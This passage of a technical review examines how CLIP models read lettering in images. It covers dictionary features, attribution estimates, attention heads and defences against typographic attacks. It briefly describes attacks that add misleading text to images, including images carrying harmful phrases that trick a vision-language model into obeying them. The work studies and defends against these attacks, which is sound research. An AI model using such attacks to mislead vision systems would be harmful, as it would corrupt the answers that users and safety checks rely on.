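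Steering experiments by Joseph and colleagues offer some indirect evidence for dictionaries. They set the activation of one feature to 150 across the image and recorded how CLIP's probabilities changed over a vocabulary of 5,000 words. A feature that moves all the probability to one word scores 1, and a feature that spreads it evenly over *n* words scores 1/*n*. Steering a quarter of the features in the last layer gave access to about 550 of the words (11%), while steering a quarter of the neurons gave access to about 50 (1%).

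This advantage, like the larger number of steerable units, comes from the size of the dictionary. A quarter of the features is about 12,000 units, and a quarter of the neurons is 192. The neurons reached about one word for every four units, and the features one for every 22. The researchers note that individual neurons can match the steering strength of features.

Steering also doesn't show whether a feature represents a written word or a pictured object. Steering one feature moved nearly all the probability to "dragon", but that feature could represent drawings of dragons, the written word, or both.

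### The choice of the last layer

In CelebA and Waterbirds, the best results came from middle layers. For typographic attacks, Joseph and colleagues studied only the last layer, for clarity, they say. Suppression at that layer was less impressive on the tasks that have controls. With the same four-point tolerance, worst-group accuracy was 83.33% on CelebA, compared with 79.44% for neurons, and 23.83% on Waterbirds, compared with 22.43%.

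The last layer may also be a poor place to separate written words from pictured objects. If ViT-B/32 resembles the CLIP model that Gjølbye and colleagues studied, word features and object features overlap most there, so subtracting one is more likely to damage the other. If the experimenter suppressed word features at a middle layer instead, attention heads in later layers could still copy information about the letters from the patches to the class token, unless the suppression also removed it from the patches.

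## Tracing CLIP's answers to features that respond to lettering

Joseph and colleagues switched off all 495 of their selected features together, so their results do not show how much any single feature contributed to a wrong answer. A month later, in May 2025, Dreyer and colleagues introduced a method that estimates this for one feature, one image and one class name at a time. They used it to look for features that CLIP relies on unexpectedly, some of which respond to lettering.

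They studied four vision transformers: ViT-B/32, B/16, L/14 and H/14 (the "Huge" size, with 14-pixel patches). Other groups trained all four on their own collections of captioned images, so none is OpenAI's original model. For each, they trained a top-k dictionary on ImageNet, with 30,000 features and 64 active at a time, and applied it to the class token after the last block. Only a normalisation and a projection come between that vector and the image embedding, so a feature's effect on the answer is easy to calculate.

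### Naming a feature by its strongest images

To find out what a feature responds to, Dreyer and colleagues collected the images that activate it most. A second model, Mobile-CLIP-S2 (a small relative of CLIP), turned these images into embeddings, and the researchers averaged them. They then compared the average *x̄<sub>j</sub>* for feature *j* with the text embedding *t* of every class name in ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet with about 21,000 classes:

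$$s_j(t) = \frac{\bar x_j \cdot t}{\|\bar x_j\|\,\|t\|} - \frac{\bar x_j \cdot t_{\text{empty}}}{\|\bar x_j\|\,\|t_{\text{empty}}\|}$$

The second term is the similarity to an empty caption, so the score is positive only if the class name fits the images better than the empty caption does. The feature's name is the class name with the highest score.

The labelling model, Mobile-CLIP-S2, is a kind of CLIP and can presumably recognise written words. A feature that responds to images of the written word "goose" could therefore be labelled "goose", just as a feature that responds to photographs of geese would be. The researchers acknowledge that misleading correlations and ambiguous language may affect Mobile-CLIP-S2, but they do not mention lettering.

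Many features are also hard to interpret. In the dictionary for ViT-L/14, 17,455 of the 30,000 features were active on at least 20 images. Most of these had low "clarity", a measure of how alike the images that most strongly activate a feature look. Clarity was higher for features that activated more strongly on those images (a correlation of 0.75), so the strongly active features are the easiest to name.

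### Activation times gradient

A feature's contribution to an answer is the amount by which the similarity between the image and the class name drops when someone sets the feature's activation to zero. Measuring this directly takes one run per feature. Dreyer and colleagues estimated it for all features at once from the gradient, the rate at which the similarity changes as the activation changes. If *y* is the similarity and *a<sub>j</sub>* the activation of feature *j*, the contribution is

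$$R_j = y - y\big|_{a_j=0} \;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

Suppose a feature has an activation of 5 on a photograph, and each extra unit would raise the similarity to "goose" by 0.004. Its estimated contribution is 0.02. CLIP multiplies similarities by 100, so this adds 2 to the score for "goose" and multiplies its odds against any class the feature does not affect by about seven. The estimate assumes that similarity changes linearly with activation, so it is less reliable for features with very large effects.

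Researchers often use a simpler technique called the logit lens, which treats the feature as if it were the only thing in the image. It passes the feature's direction through the normalisation and projection, giving a vector *v<sub>j</sub>*, and measures the cosine similarity of that vector to the text embedding. The result is one number per feature and class name, the same for every image. Dreyer and colleagues derived how their estimate relates to it. If the normalisation step's constant offset is small enough to ignore,

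$$R_j \approx a_j\, r_j \left[\text{LogitLens}_j(t) - y\,\cos(v_j, x)\right]$$

where *x* is the image embedding and *r<sub>j</sub>* is a positive factor that adjusts for the lengths of the vectors.

Unlike the logit lens, the estimate accounts for how active the feature is on the image, so an inactive feature contributes nothing even if its direction matches "goose". It also subtracts a correction. Suppose a feature has a logit lens score of 0.20 for "goose", and the image's similarity to "goose" is 0.28. If the feature's direction has a cosine of 0.1 with the image embedding, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.1 × 0.28, or about 0.17. If the cosine is 0.8, the bracket is 0.20 − 0.8 × 0.28, which is slightly negative. Similarity depends only on the embedding's direction, and an embedding that already points mostly along the feature's direction hardly turns when the feature gets stronger. In this case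 it turns slightly away from "goose", because the embedding as a whole matches "goose" better than the feature does.

### Do the estimates pick out the features that matter?

The researchers tested the estimates on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, 50 from each of 100 classes, with the correct class name as the text. In the deletion test, they switched off the ten features with the highest estimated contributions one after another and recorded the image-text similarity after each step. A better ranking makes the similarity drop faster, which leaves a smaller area under the curve. For ViT-L/14, the area was 16.76 for activation times gradient, 20.02 for the logit lens, and more than 25 when they switched off active features in random order.

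Multiplying the logit lens score by the activation gave an area of about 17, so nearly all of the improvement in the deletion test comes from taking into account how active a feature is. The correction seems to matter more in the insertion test, which starts with every feature off and restores the most important ones first. There, activation times logit lens often did worse than the gradient-based methods. The researchers suggest that in the first few steps, a feature's direction and how it combines with the others matter more than its strength.

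Activation alone was a poor guide. In ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14, the most active feature sometimes contributed nothing to the similarity or even reduced it.

The deletion and insertion tests used unaltered photographs and correct class names. Explaining a typographic attack would require estimating contributions to a wrong class name on an image with misleading writing. The formula is the same, so the method should carry over, but the tests did not check this.

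### Strong features that match no class name

The first of the two searches looks for "hidden concepts", features that contribute a lot but whose most activating images match none of the expected labels. In ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues kept features that scored low against every ImageNet-21k class name and had an average activation above 3.0 on the 20 images that activated them most. They used activation instead of contribution because a contribution depends on the particular class name. They argue that a strongly active feature can affect the answers to many captions, though their tests show that it need not affect any given one.

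The search found several features that involve writing or logos, along with features for clip art and video-game renderings. The third column gives the closest match among the kinds in the paired test. These matches are an interpretation, because the paper does not sort the features into those kinds.

| Feature in ViT-L/14 | Its strongest images show | Closest kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1149 | captions on images | text-form |
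| 5581 | watermarks | text-form, or word if one watermark dominates |
| 9941 | the letter O or the digit 0 | word, but for a single character |
| 9117 | car logos | unclear |
| 4968 | electronics branding | unclear |

These descriptions rest only on the images that activate each feature most strongly, a weakness they share with the stop sign photographs. Testing feature 1149 on scrambled captions would show whether it responds to lettering or to something else that captions share, such as a pale strip along the bottom edge of an image. Testing feature 9941 on a plain ring would show whether a round outline activates it without a character. Car logos are harder to classify, because a badge can be a picture, a word or both, and it usually appears on a car.

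The search is also unlikely to find features for the written names of ordinary things. The images that most strongly activate a feature for the written word "goose" would probably match the class name "goose", since the labelling model can read. The feature would therefore score high, and the search would discard it as an expected feature. Features for captions and watermarks are kept because no class name describes them well. The search therefore favours text-form features, as does the rule that Joseph and colleagues used to select features, though for a different reason.

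### Contributions more than three standard deviations above normal

The second search uses contributions directly, and Dreyer and colleagues ran it on ViT-B/16 with every fifth image of the ImageNet training set. For each class, they calculated how much each feature contributes to the similarity with the class name on about 200 photographs of that class. This gave a mean *μ<sub>j</sub>* and a standard deviation *σ<sub>j</sub>* for every feature. They then took images from other classes that nevertheless scored high for the class name, meaning above the class's own mean score minus 1.5 standard deviations. On these images they computed

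$$z = \frac{R_j - \mu_j}{\sigma_j}$$

and flagged any feature with *z* above 3 that was active at least ten times. They looked through the flagged features by hand and sorted the genuine failures into four groups:

- 76 involve class names with several meanings;
- 78 involve compound nouns;
- 57 involve misleading visual cues, which the researchers call spurious correlations;
- 21 involve writing in the image.

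Writing accounts for 21 of 232 cases, or 9%. Each case pairs a feature with a class name, so one feature could appear in more than one case. These counts come from ViT-B/16 alone. The paper tests other models on the images found this way but does not repeat the search for those models, so there is no comparable count of typographic features for ViT-B/32, L/14 or H/14.

The number is a lower bound on how often writing misleads this model, for two reasons. ImageNet photographs contain writing only by chance, and a case counts only if the writing resembles the name of some other ImageNet class. The search also has difficulty detecting mixed features, as a short calculation shows. Suppose that a feature is active on a fraction *p* of the photographs of a class and contributes the same amount *v* whenever it is active. Its mean contribution is *pv*, and the standard deviation is *v*√(*p*(1 − *p*)).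 On an image from another class where it also contributes *v*, the score is

$$z = \frac{v - pv}{v\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

which exceeds 3 only if *p* is below 10%. A mixed "goose" feature would be active on most photographs of geese, so a photograph with "goose" written on it would not stand out, however much the feature contributed to the wrong answer. A feature that responds to the written word alone is active on almost no photographs of geese and would stand out at once. The search thus tends to find features that respond to writing but rarely to the object, and the 21 cases cannot show how common mixed features are.

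These features are more likely to be word features, or features for fragments of words, than text-form features. A text-form feature can explain why an image resembles one particular class name only if its fixed direction happens to point towards that name. The paper shows each case as a set of 16 strongly activating images under a feature number and a class name, and runs no controls with scrambled letters or other words. The classification therefore depends on how the search works and on the researchers' reading of the images.

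The researchers did not change the writing in the photographs to see whether the score for the wrong class fell. Elsewhere in the study, they ran that kind of check on a skin cancer classifier built on a medical version of CLIP. Their method pointed to features for a red background, so they made the images redder, and accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%. This confirmed that the classifier was using the colour. The equivalent test for lettering would be to blur or replace the words in the 21 sets of images.

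### Ambiguous names and misleading captions

Two thirds of the failures involve the wording of labels rather than lettering in the image. CLIP can match a photograph of a construction crane to the name of a bird, even when the image contains no lettering, because the text encoder produces a single vector for both meanings of "crane". Compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat" cause a similar problem when a photograph matches one part of the name but not the whole. Suppressing text features in the image encoder would not fix either kind of error.

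Dreyer and colleagues measured how serious each kind of failure is by how well the class name separates true photographs of the class from the misleading ones. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen true photograph scores higher than a randomly chosen misleading one, so 0.5 is chance. They changed the captions in two ways, by averaging the embeddings of a few templates, such as "an image of a" followed by the name, and by using ImageNet's full class name, which often lists synonyms, instead of only the part before the first comma. The table gives the change in this area, with standard errors.

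| Kind of failure | Templates | Full class name | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Names with several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Misleading visual cues | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

Templates seem to help only against writing. The researchers propose that a longer caption contains more characters, so a short piece of writing in the image matches a smaller part of it. If so, part of the match is between spellings, which fits the way Defense-Prefix works. They did not test this explanation, and the templates' benefit is itself uncertain because the effect is only about two standard errors. Only the combined change is clearly larger than the noise.

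Linear classifiers that the researchers trained on the image embeddings were less easily misled by writing than captions were. This suggests that the embedding often contains enough information to distinguish a pictured object from its written name, which agrees with the projections of Materzyńska and colleagues. But the comparison favored the classifiers, because the misleading images were selected for their high caption scores in ViT-B/16. This selection also favored the larger models, ViT-L/14 and H/14, which did better on the benchmark as a whole but were tested on failures picked from a different model. Ilharco and colleagues, by contrast, found larger models more vulnerable to deliberate attacks.

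### Why a dictionary might merge a word with its object

The typography features show that a dictionary at the last layer can contain features for writing. It is less certain that the dictionary separates the word "tiger" from pictures of tigers. Training on captions pulls the word and the pictures towards the same text, and a sparsity rule favours a single feature for things that usually occur together. If the training images contain little writing, the word may also not get its own feature.

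Researchers have tested the first step only in part. *Dyslexify* says that CLIP is vulnerable to written words because it relies on captions, but presents this as background rather than as a result. Gjølbye and colleagues found the overlap that the argument predicts (a cosine similarity of 0.237), but a network trained without captions showed nearly as much.

Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations*, trained one dictionary on the outputs of both of CLIP's encoders and measured how much of each feature's activation comes from images and how much from their captions. They classed a feature as image-dominant or text-dominant if its share was more than one standard deviation from the average, and as cross-modal otherwise. Most features were cross-modal, which they attribute mainly to the training objective. The rule almost guarantees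 this majority, though, because about 68% of values in a bell-shaped distribution lie within one standard deviation of the average. Their comparison with DeCLIP, a variant of CLIP that also learns by matching images with images and texts with texts, is better evidence for this explanation. DeCLIP's features were more evenly spread between the two modalities, and more of them belonged to a single modality. The two models may also differ in other ways.

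That study concerns captions, and a feature that responds to both a photograph and its caption need not respond to writing inside a photograph. In an experiment closer to this question, Yan and colleagues took images that carry a harmful phrase and trick a vision-language model into obeying it, then adjusted them so that selected features matched those of an image with a friendly phrase. The attack's success rate fell from 80% to 25% when they matched the text-dominant features, and to 50% when they matched the image-dominant ones. If the phrases appeared as lettering, the features that mostly respond to captions also carry much of the meaning of written words in images. Yan and colleagues do not clearly state that the phrases appeared this way, and all reported rates are multiples of five, so the experiment may have had as few as 20 trials.

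The second step depends on how close the two directions are. Suppose that the picture of a tiger and the written word each add a vector of length one to the class token, with the cosine of 0.237 between them. When only one of them is present, a dictionary with a single feature halfway between the two can rebuild (1 + 0.237)/2, or 62%, of the squared length. Two separate features would also capture the other 38%. Training on captions has therefore not brought the directions close enough for one feature to represent both well. Merging them is worthwhile only if tigers and the word "tiger" nearly always appear together, or if the word appears too rarely for the loss to matter.

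If the word hardly ever appears in the training images, the dictionary will learn a feature for pictures of tigers and none for the word, rather than one merged feature for both. An image of the word will then excite the picture feature at about 24% of its usual strength, because that is how far the two directions overlap. In the paired test, this weak activation could make an object feature look weakly mixed, or it could leave no trace, since a top-k rule may drop it. The remaining 94% of the word direction's squared length would go to features for lettering or fragments of words, or end up in the reconstruction error.

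No experiment has compared these outcomes in CLIP. Dreyer and colleagues, Joseph and colleagues (for their general-purpose dictionaries) and Liu and colleagues (for their transcoder) all trained on ImageNet, so comparing the three cannot show the effect of the training images. A direct test would be to train several dictionaries on the same layer, each with different images, such as photographs with no added text, with the name of the object on them, or with unrelated words.

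### Features that change from one training run to the next

A dictionary's features also depend on the random starting point of its training. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, trained dictionaries three times each on ImageNet activations from the second-to-last layer of CLIP's ViT-B/16. With 12,288 features, a standard sparse autoencoder with an L1 penalty learned only about 4,000 that recurred across the runs, meaning that their directions had an average cosine similarity above 0.7 with their closest matches. Their own method, which learned about 9,000 recurring features, replaces the encoder with a small optimisation problem. It solves this problem for each input to find the activations that best rebuild it, then updates the dictionary.

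Dreyer and colleagues do not report training their dictionary more than once, so it is unclear whether a second dictionary for ViT-L/14 would also contain a feature for captions or for the letter O. The most active features may be more likely than the rest to reappear, but this is a guess. A word feature that appeared in every run would be much stronger evidence about CLIP than one that appeared only once, which could be an accident of training.

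To see when a dictionary finds the right features, Choi and colleagues also built artificial data from a known list of directions, with about 60 active in each example. Top-k autoencoders recovered the directions almost perfectly when there were 3,072 of them, with an average cosine similarity of 0.98. With 12,288 directions, the similarity fell to 0.18, little better than random directions would achieve. Recovery also got worse when a few directions were common and most were rare. Written words in ImageNet would be among the rare ones, so this supports the third step of the argument, though only by analogy. The experiment doesn't test the second step, which concerns things that occur together, because the artificial directions were active independently of one another.

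A larger dictionary may not split a feature that mixes words and objects into one feature for each. When Choi and colleagues compared CLIP dictionaries with 3,072 and 12,288 features, both the L1 and the top-k versions kept an almost identical feature for golden retrievers, with cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98 between the two sizes. Their own method replaced one broad feature with six narrower ones for details such as fur, tails and muzzle shapes. In another example, a broad feature for beer bottles corresponded to five narrower ones, including features for bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Beer bottles usually have printed labels, so this would be a good place to look for a feature that responds only to the writing, but the comparison did not include images of the words alone.

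## Finding the attention heads that read, without a dictionary

A dictionary is worth training only if it separates reading from seeing better than CLIP's own parts do, and attention heads are the obvious parts to compare it with. In *Towards Mechanistic Defenses Against Typographic Attacks in CLIP* (August 2025), Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues looked for the heads that carry information about writing from the patch tokens to the class token and switched them off, without training a dictionary or changing any weights. A revised version appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Dyslexify*. They studied five vision transformers from OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP, ranging from ViT-B, with 144 attention heads, to ViT-bigG, with 576.

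### When the written word reaches the class token

Hufe and colleagues first looked for the layer at which the class token begins to hold information about writing. They made a typographic version of ImageNet-100 by writing a randomly chosen class name at a random place on each photograph. At every layer, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the pictured class and one to predict the written class.

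The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model. Information about a written word therefore reaches the class token late and abruptly, though the patch tokens may have held it earlier. The word probe is also an easy reading test, since a few letters are enough to tell 100 class names apart.

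Within each layer, both probes usually became more accurate after the attention heads added their output and less accurate after the MLP added its own. The researchers therefore searched only the heads for the source of the written information. The drop in accuracy does not prove that the MLP discarded anything, since the information may survive in a form that a linear probe cannot recover.

### Scoring heads by their attention to text

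To find the heads responsible, Hufe and colleagues took 10,000 photographs with little writing in them and added text at the bottom centre of each. For every head, they measured how much of the class token's attention went to the text. If *A<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) is the head's attention weight from the class token to patch *t* of image *x*, the score is in effect

$$T = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\frac{\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{text}} A_t(x)}{\sum_{t} A_t(x)}$$

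Both sums run over patches only, so they exclude the class token's attention to itself. A head that spread its attention evenly over the patches of ViT-B would score 0.214, the share of patches in the text area. The average over all heads was 0.269, but a few heads scored up to about three times as much. These heads are all in the second half of the network, and the word probe starts to improve markedly only after the layers that contain them.

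Because the text was always in the same place, a head that favours the bottom of any photograph would also score high. Running the same photographs without text would have exposed such heads. Hufe and colleagues ran a related check on the highest-scoring head in ViT-B, using text in random places. On images with added text, this head moved attention from the class token to the patches. The untouched photographs fell into two groups by how much attention the head gave to patches, and the group with more contained incidental writing such as watermarks and copyright tags. The head's total attention to patches distinguished images with added text from the originals with an area under the ROC curve of 0.887. In this respect the head resembles a text-form feature, since its attention to patches rises when lettering is present.

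### Adding heads under a limit on lost accuracy

The researchers then built a set of heads to switch off, which they call a typographic circuit. They ranked all heads by score and went down the list from the highest, switching off each head and measuring accuracy on ordinary photographs. They kept a head off as long as the total loss in accuracy stayed below one percentage point. In the first version of the paper, the search stops at the first head that breaks this limit and leaves that head on.

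Switching off a head means setting what it adds to the class token to zero. Leaving aside the MLP, this changes the update of the class token in layer *l*, where *H<sub>i,l</sub>* is the output of head *i*:

$$h_{\text{cls}}^{\,l} = h_{\text{cls}}^{\,l-1} + \sum_i H_{i,l}(x)_{\text{cls}}, \qquad H_{i,l}(x)_{\text{cls}} \to 0 \ \text{ for every chosen head}$$

The same heads still update the patch tokens, so the defence protects only the class token. Hufe and colleagues warn that it may help less in larger vision-language models that also use the patch tokens.

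The search uses a labelled 5% sample of the ImageNet-100 training photographs and no attacked images. It switches off as many text-attending heads as the accuracy limit allows, which may differ from the number of heads that read. The first version of the paper selected 13 heads in ViT-L, 59 in ViT-bigG and 6 in ViT-B, while the second selected 29, 26 and 8. Which heads the circuit includes therefore seems to depend on details of the search as well as on CLIP.

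### Moving attention from the patches to the class token

A separate experiment tested whether these heads are harmful because they attend to the patches. Hufe and colleagues had noticed that when an image contains no text, the class token in the chosen heads puts much of its attention on itself. Attention weights must sum to one, so even when a head has nothing to copy, the weight has to go to some token, which is called an attention sink.

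The researchers set this self-attention to a fixed value *α* in every chosen head and rescaled the rest. If *A*\* is the list of the class token's weights on the patches, the new weights are

$$A^{\alpha} = \left[\;\alpha,\;\; (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A^{*}}{\sum_t A^{*}_t}\;\right]$$

where the first entry is the weight on the class token. Suppose a head puts 0.2 on the class token, 0.6 on patches with text and 0.2 on other patches. Setting *α* to 0.6 leaves 0.4 for the patches, of which 0.3 goes to the text. With *α* at 1 the patches get nothing, and with *α* at 0 the text gets 0.75, more than it had originally.

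They tried eleven values of *α* from 0 to 1. Raising *α* made the written class less probable and the pictured class more probable, while lowering it made the attack more effective. This graded response in both directions is better evidence than switching heads off would provide, because switching them off could change the answer by disturbing the network in some unrelated way.

When *α* is set to 1, the head still adds a transformed copy of the class token's own contents, much as it would on an image without text, so later layers receive something closer to their usual input than if the head's output were set to zero. Hufe and colleagues used zeroing for their defence and reweighting for the causal test. Later work adopted reweighting as a defence.

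### Gains, costs and a comparison with blurring

The second version of the paper compares switching off heads with a much simpler defence, which uses text-detection software to find the writing in each image and then blurs it. All figures are accuracy in percent.

| Model | Typographic ImageNet-100, no defence | Heads switched off | Text blurred | Clean ImageNet-100, no defence | Heads switched off |
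|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.94 | 66.84 | 68.52 | 74.36 | 75.00 |
| ViT-L | 51.90 | 72.22 | 75.12 | 79.76 | 79.52 |
| ViT-H | 54.08 | 75.34 | 79.98 | 83.74 | 83.40 |
| ViT-G | 46.70 | 68.76 | 79.56 | 83.24 | 82.58 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.90 | 78.64 | 80.84 | 85.06 | 84.72 |

Switching off heads raised accuracy on attacked images most in ViT-G, by 22.06 percentage points. ViT-G had also lost the most accuracy when the researchers added text, 36.5 points, so it recovered about 60% of its loss. The other four models recovered 72% or 73%. On clean images, accuracy fell by at most 0.66 points, and in ViT-B it rose slightly.

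Blurring did better in every model, by 10.8 points in ViT-G and by 1.7 to 4.6 in the others. Hufe and colleagues point out that it has to run on every image and doesn't help explain CLIP. Still, the result shows that accuracy could recover further if the writing had less influence. Either the writing also reaches the class token through heads outside the chosen set, especially in ViT-G, or losing the chosen heads makes objects harder to recognise when an image has text on it.

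Switching off heads also helped on photographs of real labels, with gains of 6 to 12 points on RTA-100 in the first version. On ViT-L, Defense-Prefix did better on all three sets of such photographs, but it lost some accuracy on food and aircraft photographs, where switching off heads made almost no difference.

The revised paper adds a test on WhyLesionCLIP, a version of CLIP for skin lesions. Added text lowered its accuracy on melanoma images from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off heads raised it to 81.4%. Word probes did worse on this model than on a related one for chest X-rays. The researchers suggest this is because X-rays often carry printed markers such as "R", so how well a CLIP model reads may depend on how much writing its training images contained.

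### Random directions in place of a dictionary

In July 2026, a group at the University of Virginia proposed a way to choose heads that also considers what is in the patches a head attends to. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, replace the learned directions of a dictionary with random ones. The procedure has five steps:

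1. Take 1,280 ImageNet photographs without their labels, write random text along one of the four edges of each, and record which patches contain it.
2. For each head in the last fifth of the layers, draw random direction vectors, 16 for each dimension. A head in the Base model works with 64 numbers, which makes 1,024 vectors.
3. For each vector, calculate which patches the head would have to attend to more in order to produce more of that direction.
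4. Calculate how far these patches coincide with the text, as a score from 0 to 1, and average the scores over all vectors and images.
5. Select the heads that score more than one standard deviation above the average of their layer.

The third step uses a gradient. Let *v<sub>j</sub>* be the vector that the head would copy from patch *j*, *A<sub>j</sub>* the attention weight on that patch, and *u* the random direction. The patch contains the direction to the extent *V<sub>j</sub>* = ⟨*v<sub>j</sub>*, *u*⟩, and the head's whole output contains it to the extent *F* = Σ *A<sub>j</sub>V<sub>j</sub>*. If *s<sub>j</sub>* is the attention score of patch *j* before the softmax turns the scores into weights, then

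$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,(V_j - F)$$

The result is positive if the head attends to the patch and the patch contains more of the direction than the head's output does. Liu and colleagues keep only the positive values and average them over the patches with text to get *M*<sup>+</sup> and over the other patches to get *M*<sup>−</sup>. The score is *M*<sup>+</sup>/(*M*<sup>+</sup> + *M*<sup>−</sup>).

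### What the random directions measure

Liu and colleagues justify the random vectors with a lottery argument. Any one vector is unlikely to line up with the concept of lettering, but with enough draws at least one should. If a single vector succeeds with probability *p*, the number of draws *K* needed to reach an overall probability *P* is

$$K \ge \frac{\log(1-P)}{\log(1-p)}$$

Without a safety margin, the paper's formula for *p* reduces to *N*<sup>−2*r*²</sup>, where *N* is the number of patches and *r* is the ratio of the strongest interference from other concepts to the weakest signal from the text. With 196 patches and an *r* of 0.5, about one vector in 14 succeeds. With an *r* of 1, about one in 38,000 does, and 1,024 draws would contain a successful vector less than 3% of the time. The argument therefore depends heavily on *r*, but the paper gives no measured value for it. Working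 with one head at a time should help, because a head's output has fewer dimensions and contains less that could interfere.

The lottery may not matter, however, because the method averages over all the vectors instead of picking the winners. If *o* is the head's output, *V<sub>j</sub>* − *F* equals ⟨*v<sub>j</sub>* − *o*, *u*⟩. For random *u* this is a bell-shaped random number centred on zero, and the average of its positive part is proportional to the length of *v<sub>j</sub>* − *o*. Over many vectors, the average attribution of patch *j* is therefore proportional to

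$$A_j\,\lVert v_j - o\rVert$$

The final score differs slightly because it averages ratios, but it should behave similarly. It is high when a head attends to the text patches and what it would copy from them differs from its overall output. This improves on Dyslexify's score, which uses only the attention weights. But the random directions need not correspond to anything a person would call a concept, so "concept localization" overstates what the score measures.

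### Results from 1,280 images

As a defence, Liu and colleagues applied the reweighting formula to the selected heads with *α* set to 1. They tested five CLIP models on photographs of labelled objects and on IN-100-Text, which contains ImageNet photographs to which an image-editing model had added writing in forms such as neon signs, billboards and speech bubbles. The figures are average accuracy in percent across the five models.

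| Defence | RTA-100 | 20-object photographs | PAINT photographs | IN-100-Text | Clean ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1 | 51.3 | 54.8 | 57.7 | 81.5 |
| Defense-Prefix | 63.6 | 67.8 | 67.8 | 70.1 | 81.4 |
| Dyslexify, run on the same small sample | 67.0 | 67.6 | 70.1 | 72.8 | 81.3 |
| Random directions | 71.7 | 78.7 | 74.7 | 77.0 | 81.0 |

Dyslexify's published scores on the three sets of photographs (68.5, 70.7 and 72.2), which rest on the full ImageNet-100 training set, are somewhat higher than in this rerun. The new method is still ahead on average, mostly because of its lead on the three largest models, ViT-H, ViT-G and ViT-bigG. The two methods are about level on ViT-L.

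The new method selected the heads in 7.5 to 45.7 seconds per model. Dyslexify took about an hour for ViT-B with the whole ImageNet-100 training set, though Hufe and colleagues say a much smaller sample yields nearly the same heads. The new method needs the position of the text, which the researchers know because they added it. It needs no class labels unless the user tunes the selection threshold on a calibration set instead of using the default of one standard deviation.

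A few heads account for much of the improvement in accuracy. With a stricter threshold of two standard deviations, the method selected only four heads in ViT-H, yet accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 53.4% to 66.5%. With the default threshold, it selected 15 heads and accuracy reached 76.3%. Even then, CLIP answered with the written word on 15.4% of the images.

The choice of heads also casts doubt on the idea of a single circuit for reading. Hufe and colleagues' highest-scoring head in ViT-B is in layer 6, near the middle of the network. Liu and colleagues considered only the last fifth of the layers, which excluded that head, but their defence did slightly better on ViT-B. Different sets of heads can evidently give similar protection, so a successful intervention does not show that the heads it targets are where CLIP reads.

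The gains shrank when Liu and colleagues moved to larger vision-language models that answer questions about images. Many of these models have no class token, so the researchers used the first patch token instead. They set the outputs of the selected heads in the image encoder to zero, and average accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by 0.01 to 1.73 points across seven models from the Qwen, InternVL and Gemma families.

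### Attending to text without passing on what it says

A head's attention weights do not determine what it copies from a patch, so a head could put 80% of its attention on the letters and pass on only that writing is present. Liu and colleagues, who train dictionaries for single heads in a later paper, object that Dyslexify "does not verify what the attended tokens encode".

Hufe and colleagues' experiments partly answer this objection. Changing the chosen heads' attention changes CLIP's answer, so the heads must copy something that affects it. The reweighting test also shows that they matter for which word CLIP reads. The words in the typographic ImageNet-100 are random class names, and the probability of the specific class written on the image fell as *α* rose. A signal that was the same for every word could not explain this. The revised paper adds that without these heads, the models did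 between 8 and 30 points worse at recognising words cropped from photographs.

Some of the chosen heads may not carry the word. A head in the middle of the network might write to the class token only that the image contains text, and this could cause heads in later layers to attend to the letters. Switching off the first head would then prevent reading, even though the word never passed through it. The probes cannot show which heads carry the word, because they measure the class token after whole layers. A word probe on each head's output would test this directly.

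The random-direction score comes only a little closer to showing that a head reads. It would be high for a head that copies the same distinctive "text here" vector from every word, because that vector differs from the head's usual output. Such a head would also produce attribution maps that concentrate on the lettering, like those Liu and colleagues show. Applying the paired test to the head's output, with a second word and scrambled letters, would distinguish a head that reads the word from one that only detects text.

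Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, found that the heads that attended most to text accounted for only a small part of the reading in the language half of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that answers questions about images. Switching off the 93 heads that attended most to text relative to background lowered reading accuracy by 8.2 points, against 2.1 for 93 random heads. They also compared the model's activations on each image with those on a copy with the text inpainted out, and found the directions in which the two differed most. Removing five of these directions in three layers lowered reading accuracy by 56.2 points. Choosing heads by their attention may work better in CLIP than this result suggests, because CLIP's best heads are much more selective. The most selective head in Qwen3-VL-4B had a ratio of attention to text over background of only 1.41.

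### One head, many features

Even a head that passes on words may do other things. In *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026) looked for reading heads in the language half of four vision-language models. They scored each head by how strongly its output favoured the word written on an image, which avoids the problem with attention. When they replaced the output of the top 10% of heads with an average, the models could no longer transcribe words.

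The same heads also respond to pictured things. When the researchers forced them to attend to a bird's wing instead of a word, Qwen3-VL-8B answered "feathers". In a smaller model from the same family, two of these heads attended to a subtitle when the prompt asked for a transcription, and to a mouse in the picture when it asked which animal was there. Ablation alone would have identified these as heads for reading, because reading stops without them. *Ablation shows that a task needs a head, not that the head serves only that task.*

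Other studies of such models have found similar results. *From Retrieval to Recognition* (2026) reports that reading heads overlap with heads that retrieve and copy information in general. Steinberg and Gal, however, cite an earlier study, *How Do Large Vision-Language Models See Text in Image?* (2025), as evidence that the two kinds of head are distinct. That study also found that characters with similar shapes share heads. For "1" and "i", four of the five highest-scoring heads were the same, so heads do not correspond to individual letters either.

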